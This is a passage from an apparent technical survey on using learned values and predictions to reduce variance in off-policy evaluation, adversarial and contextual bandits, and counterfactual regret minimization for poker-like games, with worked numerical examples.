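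For example, suppose the target policy's action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise for every customer, and its learned value is 0.5. The behaviour policy chose this action with probability 0.5 for half of the customers and 0.01 for the rest, so the importance weights are 2 and 100. With a threshold between these values, SWITCH uses the weighted rewards for the first group and the learned value for the second. Compared with plain weighting, this reduces the variance per sample from 30.24 to 0.42 but introduces a bias of −0.05. SWITCH has the lower mean squared error up to about 11,900 samples.

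Wang and colleagues choose the threshold by minimising the estimated variance plus an upper bound on the squared bias. The bound assumes that the learned value could be wrong by the largest possible reward every time. In the example, it allows for a bias of 0.5 instead of 0.05, so the rule returns to plain weighting after only about 119 samples. This caution gives up most of the possible gain but limits the worst-case error. Wang and colleagues prove that, with this rule, SWITCH's worst-case error is within a constant factor of the best achievable when no reliable reward model exists and the same context rarely recurs.

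On ten classification datasets converted into decision problems, a version that applies the doubly robust correction below the threshold outperformed importance weighting, the plug-in estimate and the ordinary doubly robust estimator overall. The tuned threshold did nearly as well as the best threshold chosen in hindsight. For repeated decisions without contexts, *Minimax Off-Policy Evaluation for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) proves that a well-chosen switching rule is optimal up to a constant factor, and that it becomes plain importance weighting once there is enough data.

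Capping the importance weights is an older way to reduce variance by accepting some bias. In the choice between A and B, capping B's weight at 5 instead of 10 halves the average weighted estimate from 0.6 to 0.3. The cap shifts the average much less if the analyst applies it only to the correction to a learned value. The estimate is then 0.5 plus half of the usual correction, which is an equal blend of the plug-in and corrected estimates. At 100 samples, the best weight on the corrected estimate is 0.29, which corresponds to a cap of about 2.9.

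As an alternative to a sharp cap, *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) replaces the average of the weighted rewards with a smooth function that reduces the influence of very large terms. It reports better results than other estimators when rewards are noisy or the behaviour policy's probabilities are estimated.

### Choosing the blend from logged data

Bias can also come from grouping similar actions. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Semantic ID Recommenders* (Betlei, 2026) studies recommender systems that nearly always show the highest-scoring items. On production logs, weighting by individual items left an effective sample size of about 0.3% of the records. Weighting by groups of similar items reduces the variance but introduces bias if the old and new policies choose different items within a group.

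Betlei chose the size of the groups with SLOPE, a rule that needs the variance at each level but no estimate of the bias. SLOPE starts with the smallest groups and moves to larger ones as long as all the confidence intervals overlap. The table gives the root mean squared error in simulations based on a video platform's data with 7,339 items.

| Records | Individual items | Groups chosen by SLOPE | Best group size in hindsight |
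|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.251 | 0.133 | 0.105 |
| 5,000 | 0.155 | 0.109 | 0.086 |
| 10,000 | 0.160 | 0.102 | 0.084 |

SLOPE achieved 67% to 81% of the possible improvement. However, a lower error does not always lead to a better choice between policies. If two candidate policies differ only in which items they pick within a group, grouping removes the difference the analyst wants to measure. In such cases, Betlei found that weighting by individual items ranked the candidates at least as well as grouping did.

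### Many quantities at once

Choosing a weight is much easier when an analyst estimates many quantities together. The analyst can learn little about the bias from a single gap between an unbiased estimate and a learned value, but the average squared gap over a thousand cases precisely measures the noise plus the typical squared bias.

*GameSmith* (2026), which trains language models through self-play on synthetic games, uses such a weighted average as its baseline. The mean squared error was about 0.23 for its sample means and about 0.16 for predictions from earlier batches. Averaging the two with a weight estimated from the data lowered the error to 0.10. A fixed weight did equally well, because the error changes little when the weight is near its optimum. Like the shrinkage baselines of Zeng and colleagues and of *Designing Instance-Level Sampling Schedules via REINFORCE with James-Stein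 Shrinkage* (2025), this baseline can leave the policy gradient unbiased.

James–Stein shrinkage applies the blend to the estimate itself. Suppose a vector of p unbiased estimates g has independent normal noise with variance σ² in each component, and m is a fixed target vector. The James–Stein estimate is

m + (1 − (p − 2)σ²/‖g − m‖²)(g − m).

The expected value of ‖g − m‖² is pσ² plus the total squared bias of m, so the factor in front of (g − m) approximates the best weight. For example, with 1,000 components, a noise variance of 1 and an average squared bias of 0.5, the squared distance is about 1,500, give or take 63. The estimated weight is about 0.335, close to the best weight of 0.333. The total squared error is about 333, compared with 1,000 for the unbiased estimates and 500 for the target.

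With at least three components, this estimate has a lower expected total squared error than the unbiased one, whatever the true values are. With two components, the formula applies no shrinkage. The guarantee covers only the total error, so the error of any particular component can still increase, as Oberst and colleagues note. A shrunken gradient could therefore be more accurate overall but less accurate for the few parameters that control a rare and important action.

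*Stein-Rule Shrinkage for Stochastic Gradient Estimation in High Dimensions* (Arashi and Amintoosi, 2026) shrinks the gradient of a neural network towards momentum, a running average of its earlier gradients. The method estimates the gradient's noise from statistics that Adam, a common training algorithm, already keeps. It improved on Adam on two image-classification datasets when batches were large. The paper applies shrinkage only to the gradients of the convolutional layers, because applying it to every layer made performance worse.

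These tests used a small network and no reinforcement learning. The proof also assumes normal noise with the same variance in every component, but a few very large terms can dominate an importance-weighted policy gradient.

### Confidence intervals after blending

A blend with a low mean squared error can still give a misleading confidence interval. With 100 samples and the ideal weight, the blend of the corrected and plug-in estimates has a bias of −0.071 and a standard error of 0.045. The usual 95% interval, plus or minus 0.089, contains the true value only about 65% of the time because it accounts for the standard error but not the bias.

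If the analyst knew that the learned value was off by at most 0.1, widening the blend's interval to ±0.146 would restore 95% coverage. The corrected estimate needs ±0.31, while the plug-in estimate would need only ±0.1. The plug-in estimate has a higher mean squared error than the blend, so the estimate with the lowest mean squared error does not necessarily give the shortest valid interval.

The data cannot substitute for a bound on the bias. Armstrong and colleagues explain that an interval valid for every possible bias must on average be almost as long as the unbiased estimate's interval, even when the bias is close to zero. In the newspaper example, testing for bias first and then reporting the chosen estimate's 95% interval gives coverage as low as 67%. An interval centred on the soft-thresholding estimate, with the same width as the unbiased estimate's interval, has coverage between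 93% and 98%.

Lin, Bickel and Ding (2026), in *Introducing the b-value*, propose reporting how the interval changes with the assumed bound on the bias. Their b-value is the largest bias, measured in standard errors of the unbiased estimate, at which the combined result is still statistically significant. Suppose the unbiased estimate of an effect is 1 with a standard error of 1, which is not significant alone, and a biased estimate with a tenth of the variance is 2. Combining the two by soft thresholding, with the paper's default cutoff of 1.96, gives an estimate of 1.91 and a b-value of about 1.6. A reader can then accept the effect as significant only if they believe the bias is no larger than about 1.6.

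## Loss predictions in bandit algorithms with regret bounds

In a bandit problem, the estimates help determine which data arrive next, whereas an analyst who blends two estimates works with existing data. A learner repeatedly chooses one of K actions and sees only that action's loss. In the adversarial version, the losses need not follow a probability model, and an opponent may set them to any values between 0 and 1. The learner's regret over T rounds is its expected extra loss compared with the best single action.

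### Exponential weights

The learner has to randomise, because an opponent who could predict its choice would assign a high loss to that action. The classic algorithm, Exp3, gives each action a probability p(a). After each round, it estimates the loss of the chosen action as loss/p(a) and the loss of every other action as 0, which is ordinary importance weighting. It then multiplies each probability by exp(−η × estimated loss), where η is the learning rate, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

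Estimates for rare actions are very noisy, but the algorithm gives those actions little weight. On average, each action contributes p(a) × p(a) × (loss/p(a))² = loss² to the noise term in the analysis, which is at most 1. The standard bound on the regret is therefore

(ln K)/η + ηKT.

The first term is the regret from learning slowly, and the second is the regret from reacting to noise. The best η makes them equal and gives regret of order √(KT ln K). Wei and Luo (2018) point out in *More Adaptive Algorithms for Adversarial Bandits* that this is the best possible worst-case rate up to logarithmic factors. Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000, or 0.001 per round.

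### Correcting a predicted loss

Suppose that a model gives the learner a predicted loss m(a) for every action before each round. The learner can use it in the loss estimate:

m(a) + 1[a chosen] × (loss(a) − m(a))/p(a),

where 1[a chosen] is 1 if the learner chose action a and 0 otherwise. Since the learner chooses a with probability p(a), the second term averages loss(a) − m(a), so the estimate averages loss(a) for any prediction fixed before the draw. This is the doubly robust estimate for a single decision with known probabilities. The losses here are also fixed before the draw, so an exact prediction removes all the variance.

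But even with zero variance, regret can be of order √T if the learner uses the predictions only in this way. Suppose the predictions are exact, and in each round a fair coin decides which of two actions has a loss of 1 and which has a loss of 0. The estimates then give the true losses of both actions, but only for rounds that are already over, and past flips don't help predict the next one. Over a million rounds, the learner's total loss is about 500,000, and the total for the action that turns out better is about 400 lower. A learner that chose the action with the lower predicted loss in each round would have a total loss of 0.

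### Leaning toward low predicted losses

The second way to use a prediction is to favour actions with low predicted losses before choosing. Optimistic mirror descent does this with two sets of probabilities. In its exponential-weights form, each round has three steps:

1. Start from probabilities q(a) based on past loss estimates. Multiply each by exp(−η × m(a)) and rescale to get p(a).
2. Draw an action from p and observe its loss.
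3. Return to q, multiply each q(a) by exp(−η × estimated loss) and rescale to get the next q.

The algorithm uses the prediction in place of the loss only until it observes the loss. Step 3 starts from q again, so the shift that the prediction caused in step 1 does not carry over.

*Online Learning with Predictable Sequences* (Rakhlin and Sridharan, 2012) analysed this method for learners that see the losses of all actions after each round. Let E be the sum over rounds of the largest squared prediction error among the actions. The regret bound has the form A/η + BηE, where η is the learning rate and A and B are constants, so the best η gives regret of order √E. If the predictions are useless, the bound is at most about twice the usual one.

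Accurate predictions allow a higher learning rate η, of order 1/√E. If E is a million, η is about 0.001, and a predicted loss difference of 1 between two equally likely actions raises the better one's probability only from 50% to 50.025%. If E is 100, η is about 0.1 and the probability rises to 52.5%.

With bandit feedback, exponential weights can fail when a rarely chosen action turns out better than predicted. Suppose the action has a probability of 1 in 10,000, a predicted loss of 0.7 and an actual loss of 0.2. When it is chosen, its estimated loss is about −5,000. With η = 0.005, the algorithm multiplies the action's weight by e²⁵, about 70 billion, and from then on plays almost nothing else.

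Wei and Luo prevent this with a different penalty for changing the probabilities, the log-barrier, which limits how far one observation can move them. With this penalty, the observation in the same example raises the action's probability by at most about 0.25%. The regret is then of order √(KE ln T), plus a term of order K ln T.

The algorithm doesn't need E as an input. The bound depends on the squared errors of the chosen actions, which the learner observes. The algorithm keeps a running total of these squared errors, and whenever the total is too large for the current learning rate, it halves the rate and restarts.

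For a million rounds and E = 100, √E is 10, compared with 1,000 without predictions. These figures compare rates of growth and leave out constants, which can be large. The log-barrier proof requires η to be at most 1/162, which makes one version of its bound about 4,500 for two actions at E = 100, while the standard bound for Exp3 is about 2,400. After 100 million rounds with the same E, the log-barrier bound is about 6,000 and the Exp3 bound is about 24,000.

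Random variation in the losses also counts towards E. If an action's loss is 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, a prediction of exactly 0.6 has an average squared error of 0.24. After a million rounds, E is at least about 240,000, so √E is at least about 490, compared with 1,000 for the square root of the number of rounds. Learning every action's average loss perfectly would therefore only halve the rate. Larger gains require predicting individual losses, which is possible when losses change slowly. Wei and Luo predict that each action's loss will equal its last observed loss, and their regret bound depends on how much the losses change over time. *Improved Path-length Regret Bounds for Bandits* (2019) tightens this bound by counting only the largest change among the actions in each round.

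### The cost of checking advice in many contexts

In a contextual bandit, the learner sees some information before each choice, such as a customer's details. Regret compares the learner's loss with that of the best of N policies, each of which picks an action for each context. The standard algorithm, Exp4, keeps an exponential weight for each policy and has regret of order √(KT ln N). Researchers already used corrected loss estimates in this setting because of their lower variance. Wei, Luo and Agarwal (2020) asked in *Taking a hint* how much loss predictions could lower the regret.

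With few policies, the learner can treat each one as an action and use the log-barrier algorithm, which gives regret of order √(NE), where N is the number of policies. For N = 10 and E = 100, √(NE) is about 32. Because the bound grows with √N, it is of little use for large policy classes.

Wei and colleagues prove that with about √T policies, no algorithm can achieve regret lower than the smaller of √T and √E × T^(1/4), ignoring logarithms and the number of actions. For a million rounds and E = 100, this limit is 316, compared with 10 without contexts. It holds even without an opponent, when contexts, losses and predictions are independent draws from a fixed distribution.

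The proof uses many contexts that the learner would have to check separately. For example, there could be a million rounds, two actions and 1,000 contexts that each appear 1,000 times. In every context, the predicted loss is 0.5 for action 1 and 0.658 for action 2. One policy always plays action 1, and each of 1,000 others plays action 2 in a single context and action 1 everywhere else.

In one possible environment, every prediction is exact and the first policy is best. In each of the others, action 2 has a loss of only 0.342 in one context. The prediction for that action is too high by 0.316 in each of 1,000 rounds, so E is 1,000 × 0.316² ≈ 100.

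The learner can discover the error only by playing action 2 in that context. Consider how often it does so when all the predictions are exact:

- If it plays action 2 at least half a time on average in every context, it does so at least 500 times in total. Each play costs 0.158, so its regret is at least 79.
- Otherwise, there is a context where the average is below one half, so the learner has at least a 50% chance of never playing action 2 there. If the prediction is wrong in that context, the learner then misses a gain of 0.158 in each of 1,000 rounds. Its expected regret is again at least 79.

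The general argument gives regret of order √E × T^(1/4). Without contexts, trying action 2 once would add 0.158 to the regret and reveal the error. With 1,000 contexts, the learner has to incur that regret in each of them.

The corrected loss estimates are unbiased throughout, provided the learner gives action 2 some probability in every context. But the learner gets a correction only when it plays that action, which adds to its regret. Off-policy evaluation avoids this because it uses data the old policy has already collected. In the bandit setting, using advice can therefore still increase regret even though the loss estimates are unbiased.

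### Action remapping

Wei and colleagues also give an algorithm that matches this rate when the learner knows E. It has to explore at random, because large negative loss estimates can destabilize exponential weights and a log-barrier over policies would reintroduce the factor of √N. Exploring all actions with probability μ in each round could increase the regret by as much as μT. With the best μ, the regret would be of order (ET)^(1/3), or 464 in the example.

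Their technique, action remapping, makes exploration cheaper by leaving out actions that look bad. In each round, the algorithm does the following:

1. It finds the action with the lowest predicted loss.
2. It keeps every action whose predicted loss is within σ of that minimum.
3. If a policy recommends an action outside this set, the algorithm treats it as recommending the action with the lowest predicted loss.
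4. It weights the policies using past estimates and current predictions, as in optimistic mirror descent. With probability μ, it instead picks one of the remaining actions at random.
5. It observes the loss, corrects the prediction for the chosen action and updates the policy weights.

For example, suppose the predicted losses are 0.20, 0.35 and 0.90, and σ is 0.316. The algorithm keeps the first two actions and treats a recommendation of the third as a recommendation of the first.

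All the remaining actions have similar predicted losses, so choosing among them at random adds at most σ plus twice the largest prediction error to that round's loss. Exploration therefore adds about μTσ to the total loss, plus a smaller term.

Removing an action can also add regret, because the action may be better than predicted. If the largest prediction error in a round is e, the added regret is at most 2e − σ, which is at most e²/σ because (e − σ)² cannot be negative. Over all rounds, this adds up to at most E/σ.

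Learning the best policy adds about 1/η + ηE/μ to the regret, ignoring constants, the number of actions and ln N. For a million rounds and E = 100, the best settings are μ = 0.001, σ = 0.316 and η = 0.00316. Exploration, removing actions and each of the two learning terms then add about 316 each to the regret. If E is above √T, the learner does better to ignore the predictions and run Exp4.

After remapping, the learner relies on predicted rather than observed losses for the removed actions. It never tries these actions, so it cannot correct their predictions. The proof still holds because a known limit on E also limits the resulting loss.

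### When the total error is unknown

Ideally, a learner that does not know E would have low regret when the predictions are good and regret of order √T when they are bad. Wei and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee both for large enough policy classes.

A simplified version of their argument shows the trade-off. Suppose an algorithm's regret is at most R whenever the predictions are perfect. Suppose also that the predicted loss in every context is 0.5 for action 1 and 1 for action 2. If these predictions are right, each play of action 2 adds 0.5 to the regret, so the algorithm plays it at most 2R times on average.

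Now divide the contexts into 4R groups that cover equal numbers of rounds. In at least one group, the learner plays action 2 an average of at most 0.5 times, so it has at least a 50% chance of never playing it there. Suppose the true loss of action 2 in that group is 0. If the learner never plays action 2 there, it loses 0.5 more in each of the group's T/(4R) rounds than a policy that always does. Its expected regret is therefore at least ½ × 0.5 × T/(4R) = T/(16R).

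Over a million rounds, an algorithm with regret of at most 10 under perfect predictions must therefore have regret of at least 6,250 in some other environment. An algorithm that keeps its worst-case regret at 1,000 cannot guarantee regret below about 62, even with perfect predictions. The figures of 1,000 and 62 both grow as √T, so perfect predictions improve the guarantee by at most a constant factor.

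The full proof uses more carefully chosen values for the size of the errors and the number of affected contexts, and shows that the failure can happen even when E is much smaller than √T. The policy class in this proof has on the order of T policies. The log-barrier algorithm avoids the failure when there are only a few policies.

*Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality* (2026) proves a similar trade-off for deciding when to stop renting equipment and buy it. If the purchase price is b, any algorithm whose extra cost is at most order √b when the forecast is exact must have an extra cost of at least order b log b for some bad forecast.

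As a compromise, Wei and colleagues give an algorithm with regret of order √E × T^(1/3) that does not require E as an input. It does not use remapping, because remapping might always remove good actions and the algorithm would have no way to detect this. The table compares the rates for a million rounds, leaving out constants, logarithms and the numbers of actions and policies.

| Total squared error E | No predictions | No contexts | Contexts, E known | Contexts, E unknown (compromise) |
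|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 32 | 100 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 316 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 32 | 1,000 | 3,162 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 |

E is 100 if, for example, the predictions are off by 0.01 in every round, or off by 1 in 100 of the million rounds. Even with predictions this accurate, the compromise is no better than ignoring them. If the predictions are very bad, its rate is a hundred times worse than ignoring them. *An Optimistic Algorithm for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (2024) obtains the same √E × T^(1/3) rate for contextual bandits in which the learner must also limit its total risk.

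Having several predictors does not solve the problem. Wei and colleagues prove that with M predictors, for M up to √T, the regret can be at least of order M even if one predictor is perfect. In their construction, each predictor but one predicts an excellent action in a different context. At most one of these predictions is true, and the learner has to check each of them, which adds to its regret. With 1,000 predictors and a million rounds, M equals √T, so no improvement over regret of order √T can be guaranteed. Without contexts, regret grows only logarithmically with the number of predictors.

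### Feedback on whole tasks

Two studies from 2026 extend these results to other kinds of feedback. In *Optimistic Online Learning for Coding Agents with Aggregate Feedback*, Luan, Qiu and colleagues (2026) consider a language-model agent that takes many turns to fix a software problem. At each turn, the learner chooses one of K ways to adjust the model's internal activations. A score computed from the activations predicts the reward of each choice, but the learner sees only the total reward, after the task ends.

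If the learner switches between choices during a task, it cannot attribute the prediction error to any one of them. Luan and colleagues therefore draw the random numbers used for selection once per task and reuse them at every turn. The choice then often stays the same throughout the task, even though the selection probabilities change slightly. If it stays the same, the total reward minus the total prediction is that choice's error for the task. Dividing this error by the probability of making that choice at every turn gives an unbiased correction.

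The regret is of order √(KV) plus a smaller term, where V is the squared prediction error weighted by task length. A matching lower bound shows the leading term is the best possible. As in the earlier results for bandits without contexts, the learner doesn't need to know V.

On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, the method solved 65% of tasks, compared with 62% for both the better of two fixed adjustments and an Exp3 version of the same adjustment. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, it solved 34.8% of the 89 tasks, two more than the fixed adjustment, which solved 32.6%.

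In simulations, the adaptive version's regret was several times lower than Exp3's. It hardly changed when the predictions were pure noise, so the predictions cannot explain most of that advantage. One choice was better than all the others by at least 0.15 per turn on average, which makes learning much easier than in the worst case.

### Predicting slopes instead of losses

In *Bandit Convex Optimization with Gradient Prediction Adaptivity*, Wang, Barik and Tan (2026) study decisions that are points in a continuous space, such as a set of prices. The prediction is of the loss's gradient, or how the loss changes as the decision moves. They prove that if the learner sees one loss per round, its regret can be of order √T even when the total squared error of the predicted gradients stays bounded.

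Suppose the decision is a number between 0 and 1, and the loss has a slope of either +0.0005 or −0.0005, the same in every round. Each round also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the loss, whatever the decision. Predicting a slope of zero gives a total squared error of only 0.25 over a million rounds. But always choosing the wrong end of the range gives a regret of 0.0005 per round, or 500 in total, and the noise makes it hard to tell which end is wrong. The lower bound on regret in this case is about 188. This is consistent with the √E rate for ordinary bandits, because there E includes errors in predicting the noise.

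The barrier disappears if the learner can observe the loss at two nearby points in the same round. Both losses contain the same noise, so subtracting one from the other cancels it and gives the slope between the points. The algorithm compares this observed difference with the one the predicted gradient implies, and uses the discrepancy to correct the prediction. The variance of the corrected gradient then depends mainly on the prediction error, and the regret is of order √(dS), where d is the number of dimensions and S is the expected total squared prediction error.

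Wang and colleagues also give a version that needs no advance knowledge of S or T and has the same rate up to logarithmic factors. Their lower bound is of order √S, so the dependence on S cannot be improved, although the factor of √d might not be necessary. The learner needs two losses from the same round, which a simulator can provide but a single real decision usually cannot.

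## Learned values in equilibrium-finding algorithms for games

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Programs for poker and similar games usually look for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player could gain by changing their own. The standard method is counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which runs a simple regret-minimizing rule at every decision. In large games, CFR has to learn from samples, which are noisy. Researchers have reduced the noise by using learned values as a baseline, as a replacement for observed results, or as an estimate of the value of positions beyond a limited search.

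### Regret at every decision

Kuhn poker is small enough to work through by hand. The deck has a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put one chip in the pot and get one card. Player 1 can check or bet one more chip. If player 1 bets, player 2 can call or fold. If player 1 checks, player 2 can check or bet, and if player 2 bets, player 1 must call or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

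Players cannot see each other's cards, so they must act the same way in all situations that look the same to them. A group of such situations is called an information set. For example, if player 2 holds the queen and faces a bet, player 1 may hold the jack or the king, and these two situations form one information set for player 2.

CFR starts with both players choosing at random, then computes a counterfactual value for each action in each information set. This value weights each situation by the probability that the cards and the opponent lead to it, leaving out the player's own earlier choices. CFR can therefore keep learning about decisions that the player's current strategy avoids.

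In the example, each of the two deals has probability 1/6 and player 1 bets half the time, so each situation has weight 1/12. Calling wins two chips in one deal and loses two in the other, so its value is 0. Folding loses one chip in both, so its value is −1/6. The current strategy chooses between them at random, so its value is −1/12. An action's regret is its value minus that of the current strategy, which is +1/12 for calling and −1/12 for folding.

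CFR adds up these regrets over many iterations and plays each action in proportion to its total regret, counting negative totals as zero, a rule called regret matching. Player 2 will therefore always call with the queen in the next iteration. If player 2 keeps calling, bluffing with the jack becomes unprofitable, so player 1 bluffs less. Calling with the queen then becomes less profitable too. At equilibrium, player 2 calls with the queen one third of the time.

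A player's regret for the whole game is at most the sum of the positive regrets in that player's information sets. Regret matching keeps each of these regrets to order √T after T iterations, so the player's average regret falls in proportion to 1/√T.

Low regret for both players implies an approximate equilibrium. Suppose player 1 won u chips per game on average over all iterations, and each player's average regret is at most 0.01. No fixed strategy would have won player 1 more than u + 0.01 against the strategies player 2 used. A fixed strategy earns the same average payoff against those strategies in turn as against their average, so player 2's average strategy limits any opponent to u + 0.01. By the same argument, player 1's average strategy wins at least u − 0.01 against any opponent. Best responses to the two average strategies can therefore gain at most 0.02 in total, or an average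 of 0.01 per seat.

This argument applies only to the average strategies. The strategies in individual iterations may keep cycling, as when two rock-paper-scissors players each react to the other's last move.

### Learning from single playthroughs

An exact iteration of CFR goes through the entire game, which is impossible in large games. Monte Carlo CFR (MCCFR) goes through only part of it. Outcome sampling, the form of MCCFR that does the least work per update, plays the game once and uses importance weights to keep the estimated regrets unbiased.

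These weights can become very large. If a player samples uniformly among nine moves, it makes any particular sequence of four moves once in 6,561 games, so the regrets at its next decision get a weight of 6,561. *Robust Deep Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) notes that the probability of sampling a given playthrough depends exponentially on the depth of the game.

Schmid, Burch and colleagues (2018), in *Variance Reduction in Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, quote a bound that shows how noise slows learning. With probability 1 − p, a player's average regret is at most

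(Δ + √(largest variance of a regret estimate / p)) × (number of information sets) × (number of actions) / √T,

where Δ limits the difference between the estimated values of two actions. When the variance term dominates, a hundred times the variance requires a hundred times as many iterations for the same bound.

### A baseline with recursive corrections

Schmid and colleagues reduce this noise with a method called VR-MCCFR. For each player, it keeps a baseline b(I, a) for each action a in each information set I, here any group of situations that look the same to that player, whoever acts next. After a playthrough, it works backwards from the final payoff. Its estimate for the action it sampled is

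b(I, a) + (estimate for the next situation − b(I, a)) / (probability of sampling a).

For every other action, the estimate is b(I, a). Averaging these estimates under the current strategy gives the estimate for the current situation, which the method uses one step earlier. The doubly robust estimator uses the same recursion, and AIVAT uses a similar correction to evaluate players.

The estimates are unbiased for the same reason as in the doubly robust case. At each step, dividing by the probability of sampling action a makes up for the playthroughs that skip a, and the baseline cancels on average. VR-MCCFR has to set the baseline before the playthrough, so it uses a running average of earlier estimates and updates that average afterwards.

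Schmid and colleagues illustrate the recursion with a hand of Kuhn poker in which player 1 has the king and player 2 has the queen. If player 1 bets, player 2 folds with probability 3/4 and loses one chip, or calls with probability 1/4 and loses two, so betting is worth 1.25 chips to player 1. The method samples each player's actions uniformly, so it samples a bet half the time and then a fold or a call equally often. The table shows the method's estimates of the value of betting for several sets of baselines, including the deliberately arbitrary ones from their example.

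| Baselines for fold, call, bet | No bet sampled | Bet and fold | Bet and call | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1.25 | 1.69 |
| −2, 1, 0.5 | 0.5 | 6 | −2 | 1.25 | 8.56 |
| 1, 2, 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.06 |
| 1, 2, 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0 |

The arbitrary baselines make the estimate five times as noisy as having none, but its mean is still correct.

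Schmid and colleagues tested VR-MCCFR on Leduc poker, which has six cards and two rounds of betting. The variance of the value estimates fell by a factor of about a thousand and kept falling as the baselines improved. The method needed about a tenth as many iterations as plain MCCFR.

The reduced noise also made it possible to combine sampling with CFR+, a faster variant that resets negative total regrets to zero. With plain sampling, CFR+ eventually does worse than ordinary CFR. With baselines, it needed one million iterations to reach an exploitability that took plain MCCFR hundreds of millions, a 250-fold reduction. Both the better update rule and the baselines contributed to this reduction. After a million iterations, the learned baselines did almost as well as exact ones.

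Most of the improvement required both the recursion and action-dependent baselines. The Mirage study had found that these baselines offered little extra benefit in robot control. Schmid and colleagues suspect that games differ because the environment adds more noise and strategies change differently during learning.

### What DREAM leaves in place

VR-MCCFR stores a number for every action it encounters, which is impractical in very large games. DREAM, a 2020 method by Steinberger, Lerer and Brown, uses neural networks instead. One network predicts each action's total regret from what the player can see. Another supplies the baselines by predicting the value of a full history, which is the sequence of all cards and actions so far, including hidden ones.

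The baselines reduce noise from the rest of the playthrough, but even with a perfect baseline, DREAM still multiplies each estimate by a weight for reaching the current decision. This reach weight is the 6,561 in the earlier example.

Reach weights are especially troublesome for neural networks. *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that a network trained on weighted samples has to predict the true regret divided by the probability of reaching the information set. These targets can differ by many orders of magnitude between information sets.

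### ESCHER uses the learned value directly

McAleer, Farina and colleagues (2022), in *ESCHER*, make two changes to DREAM. They estimate an action's regret as

Q̂(h, a) − average of Q̂(h, a′) under the current strategy,

where h is the full history. The final payoff of the playthrough does not appear in this formula. It affects learning only through the data used to train Q̂, which ESCHER collects in separate playthroughs.

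ESCHER also removes the reach weight. When it updates a player's regrets, it samples that player's moves from a fixed policy, usually uniform, and the opponent's moves from the opponent's current strategy. On average, the estimated regrets in an information set equal the true ones multiplied by the probability that the fixed policy makes the moves leading there. This probability is the same in every iteration, and regret matching depends only on the proportions between regrets, so the factor does not change the strategy.

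McAleer and colleagues tested each change separately on phantom tic-tac-toe and Dark Hex, board games in which players cannot see each other's moves. The table gives the variance of the estimated regrets, averaged over the first five iterations of training.

| Method | Reach weight | Correction by observed payoffs | Phantom tic-tac-toe | Dark Hex, 4 × 4 | Dark Hex, 5 × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
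| DREAM | Yes | Yes | 46 million | 280 million | 530 million |
| Ablation 2 | Yes | No | 14 million | 310 million | 200,000 |
| Ablation 1 | No | Yes | 41 | 130 | 330 |
| ESCHER | No | No | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

Removing the reach weight alone reduces the variance more than a millionfold in all three games. This does not rely on the learned value being right, since observed payoffs still correct it in Ablation 1. Removing the correction as well reduces the variance by a further factor of about 160 to 2,500, but makes the estimate depend entirely on Q̂. Both ablations played worse than ESCHER in the paper's comparisons.

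Low variance alone does not make an estimate good, since a network that gave every action the same value would produce regrets with zero variance. The figures also include real differences between positions, and they come from early in training, when DREAM's baselines were still poor.

With exact values and no neural networks, ESCHER's variance in Leduc poker was 5.3, compared with 280 for DREAM and 2,200 for plain outcome sampling. Yet all three methods reached similar exploitability in Leduc and two other small games. McAleer and colleagues suggest that variance matters more with neural networks because it makes their training unstable.

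In head-to-head matches, ESCHER was about as good as DREAM at phantom tic-tac-toe and better at 5 × 5 Dark Hex. In dark chess, where players see only part of the board, ESCHER won more than 90% of its games against DREAM. But DREAM played no better than a random player there, and because of memory limits, it trained on an eighth as many batches per iteration as in the smaller games. The networks also received only the current observation, and McAleer and colleagues did not expect any of the methods to learn a strong strategy.

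### ESCHER's bound with an inexact value

McAleer and colleagues describe ESCHER as unbiased, but their proof assumes that the value function is exact. If the learned value of an action is too high, the estimated regret is also too high, and nothing in the formula corrects the error.

Their appendix gives a bound for inexact values. Let S be the number of the player's information sets, A the largest number of actions, D the range of payoffs, and w the lowest probability that the fixed policy makes the moves leading to an information set. If no value error exceeds ε, the total regret after T iterations is, with probability at least 1 − p, at most

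(2(D + ε)AS/w) × √(2 ln(AS/p)) × √T + Sε.

The last term appears to be missing a factor of T, because the error affects every iteration. Suppose a game has a single decision between an action worth 0.5 and one worth 0.6, and the learned value of the better action is always 0.4. Regret matching settles on the worse action and loses 0.1 per iteration. After about 17,000 iterations, the total loss exceeds the printed bound for p = 0.05. If the last term is TSε, the average regret is at most Sε plus a term that shrinks as 1/√T.

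The division by w shows that long games remain difficult. If the fixed policy makes the moves leading to an information set once in 6,561 games, the √T term is multiplied by 6,561. ESCHER avoids huge weights but still rarely visits such information sets.

### Learned values at the edge of a search

A program can also use the learned value only for positions beyond a certain depth. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) describes a poker program of the same name that searches a few actions ahead each time it has to act. Within this lookahead, CFR computes regrets from the rules of the game, while a neural network estimates the values of the positions beyond it.

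Chess programs have long used a similar design, but poker needs a more complicated value function. The value of a position depends on how likely each player is to hold each hand, and those probabilities depend on the strategies that led there. DeepStack's network takes as inputs the pot size, the public cards and a probability for every hand each player might hold, and returns a value for each of those hands. CFR changes the strategies in every iteration, so the program has to query the network again each time.

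DeepStack discards its strategy after each action and computes a new one at its next decision. To stay consistent with its earlier play, it stores the probabilities of its own possible hands and how much the opponent could expect to win with each possible hand. The new strategy is aimed at keeping the opponent's expected winnings from exceeding these amounts.

The paper's supplement proves that after d such re-solving steps, the exploitability is at most

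(d + 1)k/√T + (2d + 1)jε.

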